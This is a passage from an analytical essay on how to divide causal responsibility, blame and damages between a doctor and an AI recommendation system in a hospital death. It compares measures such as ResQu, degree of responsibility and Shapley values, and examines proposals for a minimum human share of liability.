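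Epidemiologists often deal with causes that work only together. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies Rothman's epidemiological model to biology, uses the example of a lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. The lamp won't light if any of these is missing, so each is 100% causative and the total is 500%. The "pie" here is a complete set of causes, not a fixed quantity to share out. *Educational note*, a paper on types of causes, describes phenylketonuria, a disease that mainly involves intellectual disability. It requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, so the question of whether one patient's illness is 60% genetic has no good answer.

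The death in version A may have the same structure. If the system had recommended intensive care, the doctor would probably have confirmed it, and if the doctor had read the chart, they would probably have reversed the ward recommendation. Suppose that the numbers of deaths among 100 similar patients would be as follows:

| | Doctor reads the chart | Doctor does not read the chart |
|---|---|---|
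| Right recommendation | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong recommendation | 4 | 20 |

Together, the wrong recommendation and the unread chart cause 18 extra deaths. The wrong recommendation would have caused 2 of these by itself, and the unread chart 1. The other 15 happen only when both errors occur, so correcting either one would prevent all 15. A formula could split these 15 equally between the doctor and the system, but whoever chose the formula would be choosing that split, since the facts about the deaths don't determine it.

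The doctor's share would also depend on luck. Bernstein uses the term "proportionality luck" for cases in which circumstances beyond people's control change how much they contribute to an outcome. Two doctors could leave the same kind of chart unread for the same reason and have different shares because one was working with a worse system.

Bernstein also says people should be responsible only for the part of an outcome they cause. Kiener objects that causing part of an outcome is different from partly causing it. If two people each break one of a house's windows, each has caused part of the damage. A death has no such parts, so the doctor in version A partly caused all of it. The doctor's 20% therefore cannot be responsibility for a fifth of the death.

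### Dividing money

Damages do have to be divided, because the loss fixes the total compensation. If the family loses €1 million and the doctor and the hospital are each fully responsible, the family should still receive €1 million, not €2 million. A single fine imposed on several parties also has to be divided, but a regulator could instead fine each party separately, with no fixed total.

A minimum percentage therefore makes more sense for liability than for blame. But in most civil claims for harm, the defendant is either fully liable for the loss or not liable at all (Kaiserman 2017, *Partial Liability*). Kaiserman argues that defendants should instead be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. That would give percentages a legal role, but courts would need a way to measure contributions, which is hardest when the harm comes from an interaction. Kaiserman's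 proposal would not support a floor in version B, because the doctor did nothing wrong.

American courts can divide damages by cause only if the harms are distinct or there is a reasonable basis for working out how much each cause contributed to a single harm. A federal court set out this test in *State of Wash. v. United States* (1996), a case about the cost of cleaning up pollution. If a drug error had given the patient a rash and a late transfer had damaged their kidneys, a court could assign each injury to whoever caused it, but the death in version A is much harder to divide.

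The guide *What It Takes to Establish Divisible Harm Under CERCLA*, by the law firm Gordon Rees, quotes a judge who compared ways of dividing damages to ways of paying a restaurant bill. Dividing damages by cause is like asking for separate checks, so each party pays for its own meal. The alternative is like getting one bill that doesn't list the dishes and asking everyone to pay a fair share. A 20% floor would be a rule for splitting the second kind of bill. Lawmakers could adopt it to encourage people to be careful, for example, but it would not show that the doctor caused 20% of the death.

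### Who counts as the human side

A rule that humans must bear at least 20% of the liability would change nothing, because an AI system cannot be liable, as Porter and colleagues noted in 2023, and people and organisations already bear all of it. The rule could limit the machine's share if the law allowed courts to seize an AI agent's own funds, as Leibo and colleagues suggest for some agents.

The position on blame is similar. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers who write about AI responsibility still think AI systems cannot bear it, because such systems lack freedom and cannot act for reasons. Porter and colleagues warn that talk of transferring moral responsibility to AI could help people and institutions avoid their own. They count institutions as moral agents, but only in the weak sense that an institution's agency reduces to that of its members. Anyone setting a minimum share of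 human responsibility would therefore need to say whether "human" includes institutions such as hospitals.

Under current law, a floor on liability has an effect only if it names particular people, such as operators. Any extra money they pay reduces what the deployer or developer pays. Suppose the damages are €1 million, and the hospital and the developer split equally whatever the doctor does not pay. Without a floor, a court would make the doctor pay 10% in version A and nothing in version B.

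| | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, no floor | €100,000 | €450,000 | €450,000 |
| Version A, 20% floor | €200,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Version B, no floor | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Version B, 20% floor | €200,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |

The family receives €1 million in every case, if everyone can pay. The floor saves the hospital and the developer €50,000 each in version A and €100,000 each in version B, so they gain more when the doctor is blameless. In version B, the hospital and the developer are better placed than the doctor to correct the data, but the floor cuts by a fifth what each pays for failing to do so.

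If the hospital has to pay whatever its doctors owe, the doctor pays nothing, with or without the floor. In version B, the hospital's bill rises from €500,000 to €600,000 and the developer's falls to €400,000. A rule meant to make doctors more responsible would instead move €100,000 of the cost from the developer to the hospital.

A minimum human share makes more sense for causal influence, because a machine can have some of it. But influence that a measure attributes to the machine may come from other people's decisions. If the hospital's managers changed a setting so that the machine recommended transfer for 25% of patients instead of 30%, it would recommend 50 fewer transfers per 1,000 patients. Douer and Meyer's measure compares the operator with the machine, so it would not give the managers a share of their own. A low score for the doctor therefore doesn't show that humans have little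 influence, because managers or engineers may have more.

What a minimum for the operator can mean depends on the kind of responsibility:

| Kind of responsibility | Is there a fixed total? | What a minimum could mean | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | No | A minimum degree of blame, but only for operators who are at fault | Does not reduce their blame |
| Accountability | No | A duty to explain the decision, without a percentage | They may owe explanations too |
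| Causal influence | Only if the chosen measure makes the shares add up to 100% | A minimum score on a named measure | Depends on the measure |
| Damages | Yes, the amount of the loss | A minimum percentage of the payment | The deployer or the developer pays less |

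## Measuring how much the human contributed

A minimum for causal influence must specify how to measure that influence, because the available measures disagree. When the doctor in the intensive-care case confirms a recommendation, the measures give scores anywhere from 0 to 1 for that same decision. They differ in whether they average over many decisions or apply to a single event, and in what they compare the doctor's conduct with.

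### ResQu, an average over many decisions

Douer and Meyer's measure, ResQu (for "responsibility quantification"), relies on entropy, which is how information theory measures uncertainty. For a decision with two possible results, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when both results are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. To find the human's share, take the uncertainty about the final decision that remains for someone who knows the machine's output, and divide it by the uncertainty for someone who doesn't. If X is the human's decision and Y is the machine's output, then

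Share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X given Y, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair.

The hospital can calculate this from four counts. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor confirmed 285 recommended transfers to intensive care and reversed 15, and confirmed 665 recommended ward stays and reversed 35. Since 32% of the patients went to intensive care, the entropy of the decision is 0.904 bits. The doctor reversed 5% of each kind of recommendation, so the entropy that remains once the recommendation is known is 0.286 bits. The doctor's share is 0.286 divided by 0.904, or about 0.32. If the doctor reversed only 1% of each kind, the share would be about 0.09.

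The doctor reversed the decision in 5% of the cases, but the share is 0.32 because even rare reversals make decisions noticeably harder to predict. The share therefore should not be read as the percentage of cases the doctor decided.

Anyone repeating the calculation should use the formula from Douer and Meyer's original paper. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator, which would give the doctor a share of 0.29. This appears to be a misprint, because an operator who ignores the machine completely should have a share of 1, and the altered formula generally gives a different number.

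The general version of the measure accounts for everything the machine produces, not just its recommendation. Suppose the hospital's system also calculates a risk score, and the doctor reverses exactly the recommendations with scores close to the cut-off. Anyone who knew the scores could predict every reversal, so the doctor's share would be 0. A hospital that looks only at recommendations can overstate how much its doctors contribute.

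### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer also calculate what share a perfectly rational operator would have. They use signal detection theory, which describes how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of object apart, such as targets and non-targets. Targets tend to give higher readings than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two average readings, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral cut-off, a sensitivity of 1 means classifying 69% of each kind correctly, and 2.3 means 87%.

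If the operator's values for hits and mistakes match the machine's, the operator's share depends mainly on the ratio of their sensitivities. In Douer and Meyer's main example, a fifth of the objects are targets. The operator's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is nearly zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the operator, the operator determines almost everything.

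When the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, the human's share is between 40% and 60% if both are accurate and between 60% and 80% if both are poor. The share is higher in the second case because the operator has little reason to reconsider when the machine is poor.

A difference in priorities can raise the human's share even if the machine is much better. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the human's share is below 10% if their decision thresholds are similar, but rises to 40–50% if the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. For example, a doctor who fears missing a deteriorating patient has good reason to discount a system designed to save beds, even a very accurate one.

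These predictions assume that the operator knows how good the machine is and that the two rely on unrelated evidence. Both assumptions may be false in a hospital. If the system has processed the same chart the doctor reads, the doctor probably has less to add than the model predicts.

### Testing the predictions

The experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* compare these predictions with what people do. In the first, 60 students played factory inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item.

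Half of the students saw rectangles that overlapped a lot, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The other half had an easier task and a sensitivity of 2.3. Each student made 100 decisions with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 with each were mainly for practice. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

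The researchers applied the ResQu formula to the students' decisions to measure what share the students had contributed. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
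| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model's predictions were fairly accurate except when less able students worked with the strong system. These students overestimated their own ability and had almost four times the predicted influence, which made their decisions worse. With the system's help they reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, but the system alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square every time.

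A second experiment repeated this pairing with 30 students of low sensitivity and measured a similar share, 43%. The students also used another system that was just as sensitive but had a very different threshold. It caught 99.6% of defective items but wrongly flagged 65% of good ones, so only about half of its red signals were correct. The model predicted that the students' share would rise to 73% with this system, and the measured share was 85%.

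Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98, and the correlation between measured and felt contribution was 0.94. So the model ranks the conditions well, although its prediction for a single condition can be far off. Its largest errors came when the machine was much better than the person, the situation that matters most as AI systems improve. The task was also much simpler than a medical decision, and most of the participants were engineering students.

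The second experiment also shows that a hospital could raise its doctors' measured share without changing anything about the doctors, by setting the system's threshold so badly that they stopped relying on it.

### A share of zero in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied ResQu to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts flushing the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. Flushing that tank costs an average of 5,040 shekels. The operator can go and look inside first, but if the tank is empty, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

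Alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could correctly remember whether a tank was empty 90% of the time. Even if an operator thinks a tank still has milk in it, an alert means there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Checking would then waste about 748 shekels on average, while flushing straight away would waste about 11. A rational operator always flushes the tank, so the sensor completely determines the decision and the operator's share is 0.

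The researchers described to five employees an incident in which an operator had flushed a full tank. The control-room operator they asked thought the person in the incident had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar ratings. The researchers call these answers anecdotal but conclude that managers may blame operators who were right to trust the machine.

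The managers had a point, though. In the incident, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts about four hours, so a false alert was much more likely than usual. As the supervisor said, the operator could have called to ask. An average share of zero does not show that the operator could have done nothing in this case.

People's impressions are also an unreliable substitute for measurement. Carro and Lagnado (2026) found in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI system even when both performed the same action. Including a developer in the story lowered the causal ratings of the human user but not those of the AI. An inquiry that relied on such impressions might give the doctor a larger share just for being human.

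### High scores for bad decisions

ResQu's main flaw as a target is that it doesn't measure whether the human's decisions are right. The formula uses the recommendation and the final decision, but not what the patient needed.

Suppose the system is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 patients: 15 of the 300 it recommends for transfer and 35 of the 700 it recommends for the ward. Four doctors could then have the following results:

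| What the doctor does | Wrong decisions per 1,000 patients | ResQu share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms every recommendation | 50 | 0 |
| Reverses the 50 wrong recommendations | 0 | 0.32 |
| Reverses 5% of each kind at random | 95 on average | 0.32 |
| Reverses 50 correct recommendations, 5% of each kind | 100 | 0.32 |

The doctor who reverses recommendations at random corrects 2.5 errors on average and introduces 47.5 new ones, which almost doubles the number of wrong decisions without lowering the share. A doctor who decided each case by tossing a coin would have a share of 1, the highest possible. One who reversed every recommendation would have a share of 0, because the recommendation would still predict the decision perfectly.

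Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their predictions by assuming a rational operator, who departs from the machine's advice only for good reason. A rule that rewarded a high share would undermine that assumption, because a doctor who needed to reach 0.32 by the end of the month could do so by reversing some recommendations without reading the charts.

The hospital could also count how many errors each doctor corrects and how many they introduce. This would distinguish between the four doctors, but the hospital would need to know which decisions were right. It can see that a patient on the ward got worse, but if a patient in intensive care recovers, it often can't tell whether they would have recovered on the ward.

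### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for a single event as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's act to decide the outcome. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, any one of the winner's supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

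In the intensive-care case, the patient would have lived if the doctor had reversed the recommendation. The patient would also have lived if the system had recommended a transfer, assuming the doctor would have confirmed it. Nothing else would have had to change in either case, so the doctor and the system both have a degree of 1. The degrees can add up to 2 because they are not shares of a total. They are the same in version B, because the measure does not depend on whether the doctor had any reason to reverse the recommendation.

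The way an organisation divides authority can change a person's degree of responsibility. If the hospital required two doctors to agree before reversing a recommendation, and both had confirmed it, neither could have saved the patient alone. Each doctor's degree would fall to 1/2, although each had done what the single doctor did.

The degree also depends on what the investigator includes in the causal model. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy's degree is 1/2, because the bottle would have broken without her throw. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, her degree can be 1. Similarly, if no intensive-care bed was free, saving the patient would have required a bed as well as a reversal. The doctor's degree would be 1/2 if the model included beds and 1 if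 it left them out.

More recent methods still depend on the chosen model. This includes the graded score that *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) offers for models in which causes only change the probabilities of their effects.

Douer and Meyer considered 1/(k + 1) but rejected it because it applies to a known set of actions and a known outcome. A system designer needs to know how much the operator is likely to contribute over many future cases.

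Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose 2% of patients whose data resemble what the doctor sees in version B die on the ward but would have survived in intensive care. The doctor's degree of blame is then 0.02. If the warning signs in version A raise this risk to 40%, a doctor who read the chart and still confirmed the recommendation has a degree of blame of 0.40. A doctor who never opened the chart might have thought the risk was only 2%, in which case the degree of blame would be 0.02.

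Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high if it is calculated on that assumption. The formula doesn't determine which beliefs to use, so an investigator who wants to avoid rewarding ignorance can use what the doctor should have known.

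### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a total among the participants. It imagines adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each participant the average of what they add. For two participants, the doctor's share is

½ × [v(doctor) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(system)]

Here v is the harm that occurs when the named participants act as they actually did and everyone else acts carefully. A careful doctor reads the chart and acts on it, and a careful system gives the right recommendation. Death counts as 1 and survival as 0.

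| Who acts as they actually did | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only the doctor | 0 | 0 |
| Only the system | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In version A, a careful doctor would have caught the system's error, and a correct recommendation would have prevented the death even with the chart unread. The death therefore requires both failures. Whichever failure comes second in the order adds the whole harm, so the doctor and the system each have a share of 0.5. In version B, the chart gave no warning, so even a careful doctor would have confirmed the recommendation. The system's error alone causes the death, so the system has a share of 1 and the doctor 0.

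The same method works for probabilities. In the earlier example of 100 similar patients, it splits the 15 extra deaths that required both errors equally between the system and the doctor. Once the deaths that each error caused alone are added, the system is responsible for 9.5 of the 18 extra deaths (53%) and the doctor for 8.5 (47%).

The doctor's zero in version B depends on using careful conduct as the standard. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses a stricter standard, which assumes that everyone outside the group does whatever makes the harm least likely. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, compared with 60% for the second car.

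If both cars had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6). That part of the harm was unavoidable, so Mu and Najib leave it out. They divide the remaining 0.88 into 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second. The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop.

By this standard, the doctor's share in version B would be 0.5, because the doctor could have prevented the death by transferring the patient, even though there was no reason to. A rule that uses the Shapley value therefore has to specify the standard of conduct as well as the formula, since the choice of standard alone changes the doctor's share from 0 to 0.5.

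The Shapley value takes account of every combination in which a participant matters, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) shows the difference with three players, where the third can change the outcome together with either the first or the second. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 for all three. For example, saving a patient might have required a free bed from the hospital and an alarm from either the doctor or a nurse. The Shapley value would give the hospital 2/3 and the doctor and the nurse 1/6 each, because only the hospital could have provided the bed.

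*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for software failures. Under the 1/(k + 1) approach, a component that matters in just one combination can score higher than one that matters in hundreds of slightly larger combinations. The Shapley value avoids this, but it can take a lot of computation, because 20 components can form more than a million combinations. Baier and colleagues reduce the work by first identifying the components that have any responsibility.

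Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value can give more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may seem unfair when people work together. Measuring harm against careful conduct partly answers this objection, because contributing a lot with due care adds nothing to a person's share of the blame. Qi et al. also object that existing methods use actual probabilities instead of what each party should have known. This objection applies less if the calculation treats reading the chart as part of careful conduct.

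### Many decisions or one death

For the doctor in the intensive-care case, the measures give the following scores:

| Measure | What it covers | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResQu | Average over 1,000 patients | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Degree of responsibility | One death | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame, using what the doctor should have known | One death | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value, compared with careful conduct | One death | 0.5 | 0 |
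| Shapley value, compared with the best possible conduct | One death | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ResQu is the same in both versions because it describes the doctor's record, not the death. An average can even misrepresent the doctor's usual practice. Suppose the doctor sees equal numbers of patients by day and by night, and reverses 10% of recommendations by day and none at night. The overall share is still 0.32, but it is about 0.51 by day and 0 at night. If the patient died at night, the overall figure would hide that the doctor had stopped exercising independent judgement on that shift.

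An average is still the right kind of measure for a rule about how a hospital designs its reviews, because the rule applies to all the decisions the doctor will make. But when a patient dies, investigators need a measure that takes account of what happened to that patient.

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) explain that ResQu cannot be used for a single event, since one observation does not show how often each result occurs. They propose two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human, and the other estimates how reasonable the human's choice was, given that information.

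In their example, a system flags an object as a signal, which on its own implies a 72% probability that it is one. The operator's observation implies only 1%, and combining the two gives 8%. The combined estimate is much closer to the operator's, so the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator rejects the object, which turns out to be a signal. Rejecting it was still fully reasonable, given the 8% probability and the payoffs in the example.

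These measures give strange results in the intensive-care case. In version A, the doctor did not open the chart and so added no information, which makes their share of the information 0. Confirming the system's recommendation might also have been fully reasonable, given only that recommendation. In version B, suppose the doctor read the chart and it suggested the same low risk as the system did. Their share would then be 0.5. The careful doctor would have a higher share than the careless one because the measure counts the information people had, not the information they should have looked for.

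Their score for how reasonable a choice was also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff lowers a score of 0.78 to 0.61, although the options compare exactly as before.

Qi and colleagues consider AI systems that decide high-confidence cases alone and pass uncertain ones to a person. When a mistake occurs, they suggest asking whether a human working alone would have made it too. They hold the AI and the designer of the handover mechanism responsible if the person would have avoided the error, and the person responsible if the person would have made the same error and the AI had handed over the case.

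Their approach does not work for a hospital where a doctor reviews every recommendation. In version B, the doctor would have made the same mistake without the system, so it would assign them responsibility for an error they could not have detected. In version A, a doctor working alone might have read the chart and saved the patient, so it would assign responsibility to the AI and its designers, not to the doctor who relied on the AI too much.

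In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) separate causing harm from being at fault. Their auditing system for teams of machines and human supervisors keeps a signed record of every command. It computes a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree and treats a failure to act, such as a supervisor not stopping a machine, as a possible cause. It then reports separately which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference and what harm resulted. In version B, such an audit could show that the doctor was a cause with a degree of 1 but had breached no duty.

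Du and Chen also show why a causal score is not enough to establish fault. Someone could program a machine to give a harmful command only when it receives a particular colleague's message. The colleague's innocent message would then be a cause of the harm with a degree of 1. Under Du and Chen's approach, the colleague is at fault only if they also breached a duty.

Audita checks each suspected cause by rerunning the recorded events without it. In tests on teams of AI agents solving maths problems, its error in assigning responsibility was about a third that of a standard method that asks an AI judge. Exact checks require software that behaves identically each time and a complete record of how the participants influenced one another. Investigators could rerun the hospital's system with corrected data, but they would still have to judge whether the doctor would have opened the chart and what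 the doctor would have decided after reading it.

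## Setting the size of the minimum

Any amount a floor adds to the doctor's share of the damages comes out of other parties' shares. The rule's author must therefore decide whose shares to reduce and what the extra payment should achieve. A 20% floor on the operator's share is a convenient example, but the figure has no special justification.

### Two ways to reserve 20%

The simplest rule leaves a share of 20% or more alone and raises any lower share to 20%. If s is the doctor's share according to the Shapley value, then

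New share = max(s, 0.2)

Suppose the doctor's share is 0.1 and the developer's is 0.9. The rule raises the doctor's share to 0.2 and cuts the developer's to 0.8. If the hospital also has a share, the rule must specify whose share to cut. With shares of 0.1 for the doctor, 0.3 for the hospital and 0.6 for the developer, a proportional cut would leave the hospital with about 0.27 and the developer with about 0.53.

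Another rule blends the Shapley value with equal division. Game theorists call the result the egalitarian Shapley value. For n participants,

New share = (1 − a) × s + a × (1/n)

where a is the weight on equal division. A participant whose Shapley share is 0 gets a/n, so a floor of 20% for two participants requires a weight of 0.4. The formula is then 0.6s + 0.2, and a doctor with a share of 0.1 ends up with 0.26.

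| Doctor's Shapley share | Raised to at least 0.2 | Blended with equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (version B) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 (version A) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The blend also gives the developer a minimum of 20%, and it lowers every share above one half. A doctor who was the only cause of a death would pay 80% of the damages instead of all of them. As the number of participants grows, the shares depend less on what each participant did. Guaranteeing 20% to each of three participants requires a weight of 0.6. With five participants it requires a weight of 1, so each pays 20% whatever they did.

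Raising every share below 0.2 to 0.2 avoids these problems, but it removes the reward for being more careful when a share is already below that floor. Suppose the damages are €1 million and better conduct would lower the doctor's Shapley share from 0.15 to 0.05. That would save the doctor €100,000 without a floor and €60,000 under the blend, but nothing if the rule raises both shares to 0.2.

The result can also depend on how a court groups its cases. Suppose two patients die, with damages of €1 million each, and the doctor's Shapley share is 0 for the first death and 0.4 for the second. If the court handles the deaths separately, the doctor pays €200,000 for the first because of the floor and €400,000 for the second. If it handles them together, the doctor's €400,000 is already 20% of the €2 million total, so the floor adds nothing. Under the blend, the doctor pays €640,000 either way.

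### A share for someone who contributed nothing

Mu and Najib list several properties that they want a division of responsibility to have. One is the null-player property, which means that a participant who adds nothing to the harm in any combination gets a share of 0. No unconditional floor has this property, and the proof takes two lines:

1. An unconditional floor gives the operator at least f in every case, where f is greater than 0.
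2. In version B, a careful doctor would have made the same decision, so the doctor added nothing to the harm but still gets at least f.

A more sophisticated formula cannot avoid this, because the proof relies only on the floor having no exceptions. Holding the doctor to the stricter standard of the best possible conduct would give the doctor in version B a share, but it would not solve the problem. In some cases the operator could still do nothing, for example if a software fault blocked every attempt to reverse a recommendation.

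### A floor with a condition

A conditional floor applies only where the operator could have made a difference. One way to write it is

Minimum share = the smaller of 20% and the fraction of the risk that the operator could have removed

That fraction comes from comparing the risk of harm given what the operator did with the risk if the operator had acted carefully and everyone else had acted the same. In the earlier example of 100 similar patients, the wrong recommendation led to 20 deaths if the doctor did not read the chart and 4 if the doctor did. Reading it would have removed 80% of the risk in version A, so the 20% minimum applies, but none of the risk in version B, so the minimum there is 0.

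The fraction also keeps the minimum from jumping suddenly. If reading the chart would have reduced the deaths only from 20 to 19, the doctor could have removed 5% of the risk, so the minimum would be 5%. A yes-or-no condition would assign the full 20% to a doctor who could have made almost no difference.

"Could have" must mean "could have by acting carefully with the information, time and authority available." Otherwise, the condition would not protect the doctor in version B.

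The rule could also leave out harm that nobody could have prevented, as Mu and Najib do. Of the 100 patients, 2 would have died even with a correct recommendation and a careful doctor, so the minimum would cover 18 of the 20 deaths.

The conditional floor would rarely change the result when only two parties are involved. In version A, for example, the doctor's Shapley share is already 50%, above the 20% floor. The floor matters more when a harm required many parties to fail. If a death required failures by six parties, each party's Shapley share would be about 17%. The floor would raise the doctor's share to 20% and leave the other five with 16% each. If all six were operators, however, their 20% floors would add up to 120%, so the rule would have to set a joint minimum for operators instead.

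### Shares that make care worthwhile

A minimum meant to encourage care must be high enough to make care worth its cost. Suppose the expected harm on one shift is €2,000. The doctor can remove €1,000 of it by checking the charts, which costs the doctor €300 in time and effort. The developer can remove the other €1,000 by fixing the data, which costs the developer €750 per shift. Both precautions are worth taking, since together they cost €1,050 and prevent €2,000 of harm.

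If the doctor pays a share s of any damages, checking saves the doctor €1,000 × s. A doctor who considers only money will check only if s is above 0.3. The developer will fix the data only if its share is above 0.75. The two shares would have to add up to more than 1.05, so no division of a single total makes both precautions worthwhile.

| Doctor's share | Developer's share | Who takes precautions | Harm prevented minus cost |
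|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Developer | €250 |
| 28% | 72% | Nobody | €0 |
| 35% | 65% | Doctor | €700 |
| 100% | 100% | Both | €950 |

With a floor of 20%, the developer would fix the data, but this doctor would not check anything. Raising the floor to 28% would be worse, because the developer would stop fixing the data and the doctor still would not check. At 35%, the doctor would check, which is the more worthwhile of the two precautions, but the developer would do nothing.

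The share of damages a person must bear to make a precaution worthwhile is the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents. A single total of damages can give everyone a large enough share if these ratios add up to less than 1, which is likely when precautions cost little and the harm is grave. Suppose that reading all 700 charts of the patients recommended for the ward costs the doctor €7,000 in time. If 35 of those patients resemble the one in version A, reading the charts would prevent 5.6 deaths on average. At €1 million per death, the doctor would need to bear only about 0.13% of the damages. A 20% floor would be far more than necessary, although the calculation assumes that the doctor judges small risks accurately and has no insurance to cover the damages.

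### Why adjustable care makes the problem worse

Checking a chart was all or nothing in this example, but in practice a doctor can spend a little more or less time on each patient. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) examined people who adjust their effort in this way and share what they jointly produce. If nobody can observe individual effort, and the members together must receive exactly what the team produces, no sharing rule will lead everyone to choose the efficient level of effort.

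Border (2004) fills in the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes. At the efficient level of effort, the last bit of effort costs each member exactly as much as it adds to the team's income. If one member works slightly less and income falls by €1, that member saves about €1 of effort, and so must lose at least €1 of pay to be deterred. But nobody knows who worked less, so every member's pay has to fall by at least €1. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by at least €5, although the team has only €1 less to share.

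The same reasoning applies to two parties who divide damages. At the efficient level of care, the last euro spent on care prevents one euro of expected harm. A doctor who pays 20% of the damages saves only 20 cents by spending that euro, and so spends too little on care. The doctor and the developer would each have to bear 100% of the harm to take the efficient amount of care, but their shares add up to only 100%.

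One solution is to give up the fixed total. Border describes a scheme that pays each member a bonus if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus exceeds the member's cost of effort, but together the bonuses add up to less than the output, so some money is always left over. Holmstrom concludes that an outsider is useful for running such schemes, which gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships.

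The equivalent for damages would be to make the doctor and the developer each pay the full €1 million, with the family receiving €1 million and the state the rest. The economist Steven Shavell has made a related proposal for automated vehicles, in which liable parties would pay all the damages to the state. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) object that people who receive nothing have little reason to sue. Paying the family in full and giving the state only the excess would avoid this objection, but the doctor would still face a very large bill.

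The effect of such bills also depends on people's attitudes to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work if team members dislike risk. Rasmusen's alternative keeps the total fixed by punishing all members but one when the result is bad. It can achieve efficient effort in more situations than any other contract with a fixed total. However, a hospital would struggle to justify sparing one person who may have been careless.

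*Joint Production in Teams* proves that an efficient division of a fixed total generally exists if the result has enough separate dimensions. Two parties who each choose one level of care need a result with at least three. A hospital might be able to track deaths, needless transfers and delays in treatment separately, but a court that sees only one death could not use this solution.

### How negligence rules avoid the problem

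Courts can often observe more than the result. They can ask whether the doctor read the chart and whether the developer tested the data. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, analyses rules that make payment depend on such conduct. Applied to the hospital, a standard negligence rule works as follows:

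| | Developer careful | Developer careless |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor careful | The family bears the loss | The developer pays everything |
| Doctor careless | The doctor pays everything | They split the damages |

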